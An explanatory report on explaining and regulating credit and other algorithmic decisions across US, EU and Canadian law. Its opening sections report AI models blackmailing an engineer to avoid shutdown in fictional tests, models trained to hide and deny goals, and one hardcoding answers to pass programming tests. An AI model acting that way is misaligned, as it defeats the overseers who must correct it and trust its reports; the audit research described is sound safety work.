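In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also studied how to make a model's behaviour match its stated values. When tested on fictional dilemmas, models had done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on cases similar to the test improved its score on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those dilemmas were quite different from the ones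 in the test. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

That is good evidence that stated reasons can influence behaviour beyond the training examples, but it doesn't show how far beyond. In a December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An official can therefore use a constitution to decide what to ask a developer, but she needs separate tests for each situation she cares about.

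### Searching for an undisclosed goal

A developer could also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue a goal that isn't in any document. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover such a goal. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. If a reward model overrated long answers, for instance, a model with this objective would write long answers even when short ones were better. Teams who had not been told about the objective then investigated the model.

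Three of the four teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to having samples of the training data, and notes that the team without these samples failed. That team also lacked access to the model's weights, so the experiment can't show which of the two it needed more. Four teams are too few to show how reliable any method is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then to deny it. They used two methods for each of these two steps, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The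 researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most effective tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many openings for a text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the chat format. Tools that examine a model's internals were less effective. They raised the average from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but slightly reduced success on models with the stronger training in denial.

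Some of the failures occurred because the investigator didn't think of the right hypothesis, which bears directly on premise 2. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a relevant clue from the model's internals by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. A stronger investigator might have found the cheating, but the result is a reason not to assume that seeing a model's internals leads to the right questions.

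Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When the investigator could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples included such users.

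The tool that has models continue a text probably works for a similar reason. It was most effective on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which they could partly reproduce. In both cases, the investigator was recovering traces of the training data, which Marks and colleagues gave to their successful teams. An official who suspects a hidden goal should therefore ask for samples of the training data as well as the weights, and perhaps for the data first. Nobody has tested this advice on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly to deny their hidden behaviour. No tool improved the investigator's success on these models by more than about two percentage points, and the investigator never had their training data.

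## What existing law asks to have explained

Officials can demand design records or training data only if a rule entitles them to it, and a refused applicant depends on what the lender is required to tell her. The table lists the main rules on explaining credit models in the United States, the European Union and Canada, and an EU rule on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It sorts the rules by Selbst's three layers: what happened in one case, how the firm decides in general, and why it decides that way.

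| Rule | Who gets the explanation | Layer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Refused applicants | What | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | People affected by automated decisions | How | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | Loan applicants | What and how | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
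| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People affected by high-risk systems | What, and some of the how | Start date unclear |
| AI Act, Annex IV (EU) | Authorities | How and why | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex XI (EU) | Authorities | How and why | Applies from 2 August 2025 |
| Model risk guidance, SR 26-2 (US) | Banks' reviewers and supervisors | How and why | Current, but not enforceable |
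| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Institutions' reviewers and supervisors | How and why | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

Applicants have enforceable rights to explanations of the "what" layer and part of the "how" layer. Explanations of the "why" layer go mainly to officials and firms' own reviewers, and most rules requiring them either don't apply yet or aren't binding.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

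Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must state its principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties for lenders that use a report from an outside company. The lender must identify the company, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, so a borrower whose rental history counted against her has different rights depending on where the lender got that history. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. The official commentary on Regulation B likewise advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

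These notices cover only the what layer. Under the same commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write only "length of residence". On the scale Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who had lived at her address for two years scored lower than a newcomer. If the notice gave length of residence as the reason, she would probably conclude, wrongly, that she had moved too recently.

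Lenders also have some freedom to choose which reasons to give. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scorecards, which compare the applicant's points on each feature with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose she earns 27 points for residence and 20 for income. If all applicants average 30 for residence and 35 for income, her main shortfall is in income. If those who only just passed average 38 for residence and 24 for income, her main shortfall is in residence. Either notice would be acceptable, but she would learn different things from them.

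Both methods treat each feature as having its own points, which is true of a scorecard but not of the 500 trees. Suppose the trees penalise parental leave by deducting 40 points when an applicant has had both a spell of low income and a later cut in pay, but deduct nothing for either alone. If the combination is rare, SHAP would attribute about 20 points to each fact, and the notice might list "income history" and "current pay". An applicant would wrongly infer that each counts separately, and she could not tell from the notice that the lender was penalising parental leave.

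A short list of reasons can also leave out most of the explanation. Suppose an applicant scores 60 points below the average for successful applicants, and the four features that contribute most to the gap account for 8, 7, 6 and 5 points. Those four reasons explain 26 points. The remaining 34 come from the other 36 features, none of which matters much alone. The lender could still refuse her even if she fixed all four problems.

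A lender that used a language model to assess applications might copy the model's own explanation into the notice. Mayne and colleagues found that such explanations are sometimes misleading, so some of those notices would misinform applicants about what affected the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in two circulars. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the first required lenders to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify any. A lender that couldn't do so would in effect have had to stop using the model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist unless those reasons accurately and specifically described the real ones.

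The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its page *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, but the bureau's official statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in effect. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. In July 2026 Liput (2026), the head of a mortgage fraud-prevention company, wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau had issued a new circular in May with much the same content. His description is so close to the 2022 circular that he may have confused the two.

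Another recent change matters more for the why layer. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB removed the "effects test", better known as disparate impact, from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lender could have to justify a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. Officials could then ask what purpose the practice served and whether a less harmful practice would have worked as well. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, but someone who finds a gap between groups in a lender's decisions can no longer use Regulation B to demand a justification. For home loans, they may be able to rely on the Fair Housing Act instead.

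The concern behind the test remains. In November, the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to more than a list of reasons. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

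The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the firm claimed a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law. The city council of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided the firm had already told her enough, so CK went to court again.

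The Viennese court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

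The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A firm can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender whose model has 500 decision trees therefore can't meet its duty by sending an applicant the model's 31,500 tests. Nor can a firm refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated.

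The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but they left that decision to the Viennese court. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

However, a counterfactual belongs to the what layer, while "procedure and principles" belong to the how layer. A counterfactual can also omit the fact that an applicant would most want to contest. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data a firm might use. Suppose a firm would have accepted an applicant if she had earned €2,000 more, or if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are true, and a firm that can choose between them will mention her income and leave out her sex.

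The words "actually applied" are more demanding, because they rule out an explanation that is easy to read but wrong. The court held that CK could ask why the assessment that led to her refusal differed from the favourable one she had seen. But some models have no description that is both short and exact, so firms will sometimes have to omit details. The court did not say how much they may omit.

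The Court of Justice found that Austria could not have a general rule denying applicants access to information because it contains trade secrets. A firm that claims a secret must show the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This review is useful even when the applicant sees little, because someone other than the firm can check the explanation. The process is also slow, as more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment.

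European data protection authorities have gone a little further towards the why layer. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes guidelines that recommend telling people why a firm considers certain kinds of data and why a profile is relevant to the decision. These are recommendations for good practice, so an applicant can't insist on them as she can on the procedure and principles.

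The right also covers only decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice extended this coverage by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender that receives it relies on it heavily. But the rule probably still doesn't cover a lender whose staff seriously weigh the score against other evidence.

### Two newer rights for borrowers

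The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 helps some of the people in that gap. It applies from 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review its decision. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so the details will vary, and the directive is too new for any useful case law.

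Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more kinds of decision but entitles people to less explanation. It applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. A person harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would add little for someone in CK's position. It would help more where an employee made the final decision and no special law like the credit directive applied, for example when an employer used a model to rank job applicants.

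It is unclear when this right begins. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The postponed duties are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, Chapter III also defines high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

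### Rules on purposes and design choices

None of these rights clearly entitles an applicant to know whether a lender set out to predict default or profit. Officials will be able to find out from the documents that Annex IV of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to prepare. The maker has to record its key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, where the data came from, and how it tested the system, including for discriminatory effects. If the maker of the health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had kept such documents, they should have shown that the model predicted costs, which the researchers needed to know to explain the racial gap.

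Annex IV also covers trade-offs, but only those among technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. A lender that accepted more missed payments in return for more late fees would not have to record that choice under this heading. The annex also doesn't expressly require the maker to list the alternatives it rejected, though Selbst and Barocas thought such a list especially important. Authorities can ask to see the file, but applicants can't. The duty to keep the file starts on 2 December 2027 for credit models.

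Annex XI contains a similar list for general-purpose models. Developers must document the training process, the data, the key design choices and their rationale, and what the model is designed to optimise for. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 for models they released earlier. The July amendments did not remove these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the EU rolled back nothing that was already in force.

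Annex XI requires less information about a model's goals than it appears to, because a language model's training objective reveals very little about how its developer wants it to behave. The annex doesn't mention trade-offs.

In the United States, bank regulators asked for this kind of documentation in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for records detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. In SR 26-2, which replaced it in April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators describe documentation mainly as useful for continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and fixing models. They still suggest that developers begin with a clear statement of purpose. They also recommend "effective challenge" by experts who have the independence to criticise a model and the standing to get it changed.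 A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the regulators still expect the bank to understand the design.

A reviewer with this role could ask why a lender chose profit rather than default as its target variable. But the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that makes money by seeking out late payers poses little model risk by that definition, unless it leads to fines or lawsuits. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so a bank that used a language model to assess loans would have to work out its own suitable controls. The regulators may yet offer more detail, since PYMNTS reports that one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

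Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), comes closer to raising normative questions. Under its *Guideline E-23*, banks and insurers should set out a rationale for each new model, including its purpose, how they will use its outputs and the risks of that use. For AI models, they may also need to consider whether the outcomes could be biased or have negative social and ethical implications. OSFI suggests involving legal or ethics professionals where appropriate.

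Under the guideline, institutions should also decide how explainable a model needs to be before they build it. The level can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effects on customers. If they choose a black box, they should consider what other controls it requires, and independent reviewers can later check whether its outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. This is more workable than requiring every model to be fully explainable. But OSFI leaves each institution to set its own standard, and it too defines model risk by the financial impact on the institution, although this includes damage to its reputation.

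### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The rights in EU law are partly meant to help people challenge decisions, but there is little evidence that typical explanations help. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. In nine questionnaires and six interviews, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any method complied with the GDPR. The sample was tiny, and the researchers designed the study before the judgment in CK's case. But the participants worked on law and AI, so ordinary applicants would probably find the explanations at least as difficult.

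Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even an explanation an applicant understands may not help her overturn a refusal. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which the applicant accepts the decision and asks what she should change. To contest it, she needs evidence that the lender misjudged her by its own standards.

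Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. If p(x) is the true probability for people with features x, the lender should follow this rule:

approve if p(x) > τ

The lender doesn't know p(x), so it uses the model's estimate, p̂(x). A decision is "epistemically" incorrect if the lender would have decided differently with the true probability and correct data. It is "normatively" incorrect if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, or approves someone who would not.

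Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems wrong, and if it is, the model's estimates must be inaccurate for some applications similar to hers. But the estimate for her own application may be accurate, or inaccurate by too little to matter. If the threshold for approval is 90%, she would be rejected whether the model gave her 80% or the correct 84%.

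A counterfactual explanation has the same weakness. If the lender would approve someone almost identical to the applicant, she may feel that it should treat them alike. If it should, one of the two decisions is wrong, but that could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such explanations show only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The applicant could show that the lender had incorrect data about her. She could present a fact that the lender ignored and that outweighs the rest, such as a signed contract for a much better-paid job. Or she could show that other models, equally well supported by data and theory, would have approved her. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence.

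The first two reasons are convincing, and the right to see one's own data is well established. Disagreement between models is a less convincing reason to reverse a decision, because equally good models will often disagree about applicants near the threshold. Only refused applicants would complain, so a lender that reversed its decision every time models disagreed would in effect lower its threshold.

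Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately exclude challenges to the lender's principles from their framework. If people who return from parental leave on reduced pay default more often, a refusal on that ground can be epistemically correct, and the applicant has nothing to contest under these definitions. Selbst and Barocas wanted explanations partly so that people could object to accurate but unacceptable grounds. Freiesleben and colleagues don't show that explanations are useless for that purpose.

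*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who got no evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11 cases. Those with partial evidence, such as patterns in its outputs, succeeded in 56 of 58, and those with full evidence in 45 of 51. All six failures in the last group concerned online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, shields from liability.

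The contrast doesn't show that access to evidence wins cases. People tend to bring and pursue the challenges they expect to win, and Stewart warns that this almost certainly affects the results. He also coded every case himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with a strong case can usually do. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still going on, so the 1 in 11 figure could easily change.

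Some people need little explanation, as one of the cases shows. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a claim that its software rejected older applicants. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the company turned down one woman but offered her an interview when she applied again with a later date of birth. She didn't need to know how the software worked, because she had in effect run it twice with one fact changed. But she had to guess which fact to change, and guessing would be much harder if the software penalised a combination of facts.

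In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and I. Glenn Cohen object to the kind of explanation that lawmakers are likely to get. They argue that people who demand explanations want the actual reasons for a decision, but receive a separate account produced afterwards. In their view, such accounts often can't guide a person's plans, reveal the real reasons, or support moral and legal judgements such as blame. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between an interpretable model and an opaque one that may be more accurate.

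This objection is strong against notices that rely on SHAP, because an applicant may mistake a feature's share of the score for a reason. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model. The statement "You would have got the contract with €2,000 more income" is either true or false of the model, even though it leaves out most of what the model does.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a broader defence of explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), based on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them and hold decision-makers to account if they break the rules or the rules are unfair. On this view, an explanation can be valuable even if the decision stands. A refused applicant might use it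 to choose another lender, or to campaign with others against a rule that penalises parents.

Vredenburgh's argument supports a more demanding right than US law provides, because people can't use an explanation like "length of residence" to plan unless they know whether a longer or shorter stay is better. It also requires explanations to be true, so it doesn't justify the methods that Babic and Cohen criticise. To argue that a rule is unfair, a person also needs to know its purpose, but current law mostly gives that information only to officials.

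A duty to explain may also help before anyone reads an explanation. A lender that must give specific reasons has an incentive to choose a model whose reasons it can state, and Selbst and Barocas suspect this is why many US lenders keep their models simple. Studies of contested decisions would miss this benefit, because it consists of simpler models and perhaps fewer bad refusals. But the incentive depends on regulators requiring accurate reasons, because a lender that can attach SHAP values to any model and copy the top four into a letter has little reason to keep the model simple.

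## What rules could require instead of disclosure

A duty to explain leaves a lender free to choose its model. Lawmakers could restrict that choice, test what the model does, or regulate how the lender behaves before and after using it. An official who can't read a model loses a way to predict its outputs and a way to find the normative questions. The alternatives differ in how well they make up for each loss and in their drawbacks.

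### Allowing only readable models

The simplest alternative is to prohibit models like the 500 trees and make lenders use something like the three-line scorecard. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this would usually reduce accuracy only slightly when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or the number of missed payments.

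Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that could also predict reoffending. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the list have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

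CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the past cases. The search took less than a minute.

Anyone can predict what the list will do, and it immediately raises normative questions. One is whether a court may treat a 19-year-old man as more dangerous than a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Another is whether arrest is the right target variable, since police may arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct. A short list also leaves less room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 answers each, will contain at least one error.

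COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that one secret model is no better than a short public one, but not whether readable models can match the best machine learning. Her work on failures in New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Researchers gained much more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data.

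*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, suggests running several very different algorithms on the same data as a rough test of whether a simple model will do. If they perform about equally well, many good models probably exist, and a simple one may be among them. A regulator could easily ask for this test. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that researchers can now find sets of nearly equally accurate models and check whether any is fairer than the one in use. That would help establish what else the lender could have used, which can't be learned from any single model, however readable it is.

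Recent tests of readable models gave mixed results. In *XNNTab* (2025), where a perfect score is 1, a single decision tree came close to boosted trees, a large collection of trees like the lender's, on one dataset (0.787 against 0.815) but fell far behind on another (0.448 against 0.638). A new type of network that its developers class as fully interpretable nearly matched the boosted trees on the second dataset (0.634) but trailed them on a third (0.878 against 0.942). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The best at predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and explainable boosting machines, which add up curves like those in the later pneumonia model. Methods limited to very few rules took much longer to train.

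Some tasks do seem to need complex models. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models that add up separate effects lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, although they remain competitive on small tables of data. Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets, and the top one, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95% of its comparisons with the others. A win rate doesn't measure how much better a method is, so a readable model that lost every comparison might still be accurate enough for lending.

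Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would prohibit an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A firm that sells opaque models has little reason to look hard for a readable one, so Rudin would hold the firm accountable if an equally accurate readable model exists, which gives rivals and academics a reason to look. The milder rule would only make firms report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar rule for banks, which would have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a range of quite different scenarios.

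The milder rule seems the better place to start, since it costs little and produces the evidence a regulator would need to enforce the stricter one. Neither rule would do much about large language models, which have no readable equivalent. The stricter rule would also reduce the income of companies that charge for each prediction, and Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model instead. Readable models also take more time and expertise to build, but she thinks the extra effort is worthwhile where a mistake can keep someone in prison.

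### Auditing for the feared difference

Rudin wants officials to be able to read the whole model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) asked how much an official could achieve by reading only a summary. They describe regulation as a game between a lender and an official. The lender wants its model to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The official wants accuracy too, but she also cares about something the lender doesn't, such as the gap between groups or losses in a recession.

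In the version they solve, both players know the statistics of the population, including how often each kind of applicant repays, and the official knows which model she would choose herself. The lender's finished model has too many parts for her to take in, so she sees only the weighted sum of a few features that comes closest to the model's scores. She first announces what those weights must be, and the lender then picks the most accurate model whose summary has those weights. The lender therefore follows her requirements on everything the summary covers but is free to choose the rest.

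She could instead ban complex models and dictate a simple one. That would give her full control, but over a model that misses whatever a few features can't express. Let f be the most accurate model and g the model the official would choose. Blattner and colleagues prove that she does better by allowing complex models and auditing them if

the part of (f − g) that the summary misses < the part of g that a simple model misses

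Each side is an average squared error. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense if the players' disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if the official's ideal model is nearly simple anyway. Otherwise the ban is inefficient. The left side also implies that the audit's summary should use the features that best predict the disagreement, f − g, whereas many explanation tools use the features that best describe f.

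In an invented example, half of a lender's applicants have missed a payment. One in five has had a career break, both among those who have missed a payment and among those who haven't. Each applicant's score is their percentage chance of repaying. An official who can examine only one feature wants the lender to add 10 points for a career break, because she thinks lenders should bear some of the cost of parental leave.

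| Applicant | Share | Lender's choice | Official's choice | Simple model | Audit of average behaviour | Targeted audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, no break | 40% | 90 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| No missed payment, break | 10% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Missed payment, no break | 40% | 70 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 70 |
| Missed payment, break | 10% | 50 | 60 | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| Official's loss (average squared error) | | 20 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

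An audit of average behaviour looks at missed payments, because they explain more of the scores than career breaks do. The official requires an average score of 90 for people without a missed payment and 68 for people with one. The lender complies by adding 2 points to every score, but a career break still lowers an applicant's score by 10 or 20 points. Even the simple model, which uses only missed payments, would be better for the official. The targeted audit looks at career breaks. The official requires an average score of 80 for people without a break and 75 for people with one, and the lender adds 10 points for everyone who has had a break, as she wanted. The lender also prefers this to the simple model, because its loss relative to its own choice is 20 under the targeted audit and 44 under the simple model.

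The example depends on the lender caring about accurate scores. Suppose it cares only about whom it approves, and the cut-off is 85. It could keep the score at 80 for applicants who have had a break but not missed a payment, and raise it from 50 to 70 for those who have done both. The average would be 75, as the official required, and nobody with a break would get a loan. The official could prevent this by auditing decisions instead of scores, an extension that Blattner and colleagues mention.

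They also find that a ban on flexible models can create a conflict where none existed. Suppose a hospital's patients are older than those in a software vendor's data, but the hospital and the vendor agree on how likely each kind of patient is to be ill. With enough data, a flexible model can predict accurately for every kind of patient, which suits them both. A simple model has to give up accuracy on some kinds of patient to gain it on others, and the hospital and the vendor would want different trade-offs.

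To test the theory on lending, the researchers used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. A lender's boosted-tree model used 518 features to predict default within two years, and approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The model did not use race, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. The simple model and both audits each used five features.

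| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, audit of average behaviour | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.1031 |

The audit of average behaviour relied on signs of past payment trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted audit included features that reveal more about access to credit, such as the average limit on a person's cards. The targeted audit removed the gap in approvals, and the resulting model was still more accurate than the simple one.

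In a second test, the official cared only about a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently refused would all repay in good times and all default in a recession. In the recession, the simple model had an error of 0.196, the unaudited complex model 0.178, and the two audited models about 0.156 each. The choice of audit hardly mattered, because similar features predicted defaults in ordinary times and in a recession.

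The simple model in these tests is a weak comparison. A regression that used only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, much lower than the five-feature model's and the same as the complex model's under the targeted audit. (The score summarizes many facts, so this regression isn't a readable alternative.) A weighted sum of all 518 features had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees. Blattner and colleagues report that their results held with ten and twenty features, but they compared the audits only with weighted sums, not with the short rule lists or additive curves that Rudin and Caruana favour. They have shown that a well-aimed audit can outperform a crude simple model, but the best readable model might do better.

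A targeted audit restores the official's ability to predict the one effect she fears. It doesn't help her find normative questions, because she has to know what she and the lender disagree about before she can choose the features. The theory also assumes she has a precise ideal model, but Coyle and Weller observed that politicians often keep their aims vague.

### Judging outcomes instead of inputs

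Lending law has traditionally restricted the inputs to lending decisions, mainly by forbidding lenders to consider race or sex. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues that this no longer works, because a flexible model with many features can reconstruct an excluded feature from the others.

Deleting the obvious proxies for a group doesn't help much, because traits that don't look like proxies individually can together predict who belongs to it. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other have some harmless trait, such as shopping at a particular chain. Guessing a person's group from that trait alone is right 60% of the time. With 21 independent traits of the same strength, a majority vote is right about 83% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98%. Real traits overlap, so a lender would need more of them, but some lenders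 have hundreds.

Gillis used detailed mortgage records to simulate a lender that sets prices with machine learning. She found that excluding protected characteristics did not stop the model from using the information they contain, and that including them could reduce disparities, for example when a gap in credit history is a sign of risk in one group but not in another. She also rejects limiting lenders to a list of approved inputs because it makes predictions less accurate. This can hurt people whom lenders have historically excluded and who need unusual evidence to show that they are reliable.

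She would have regulators examine the prices by applying a lender's pricing rule to a set of borrowers and checking whether similar people in different groups would pay different amounts. Regulators could then predict group differences again, before the lender uses the rule on anyone. They would also have to decide which borrowers count as similar and how large a difference is acceptable, two normative questions that a ban on inputs lets them avoid. If they treat people with equal incomes as similar, they may find a gap that disappears when they compare people with equal savings.

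The approach has become harder to apply in the United States since July 2026, when the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Gillis argues that outcomes matter even in cases of deliberate discrimination, since inputs no longer reveal whether a model is using race. If courts accepted this argument, outcome tests would keep a role in US credit law.

### Regulating how developers work

A regulator may be unable to specify what a good model looks like or to measure the harm it does. In an influential 2003 article on management-based regulation, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that regulators in this position should regulate the firm's planning. The standard example is food safety. Inspectors can't test every sausage, and factories differ too much to follow one set of instructions. The law therefore makes each producer work out where contamination could occur, set controls at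 those points and keep records. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum recommend the same approach to AI because AI systems and their uses vary so much.

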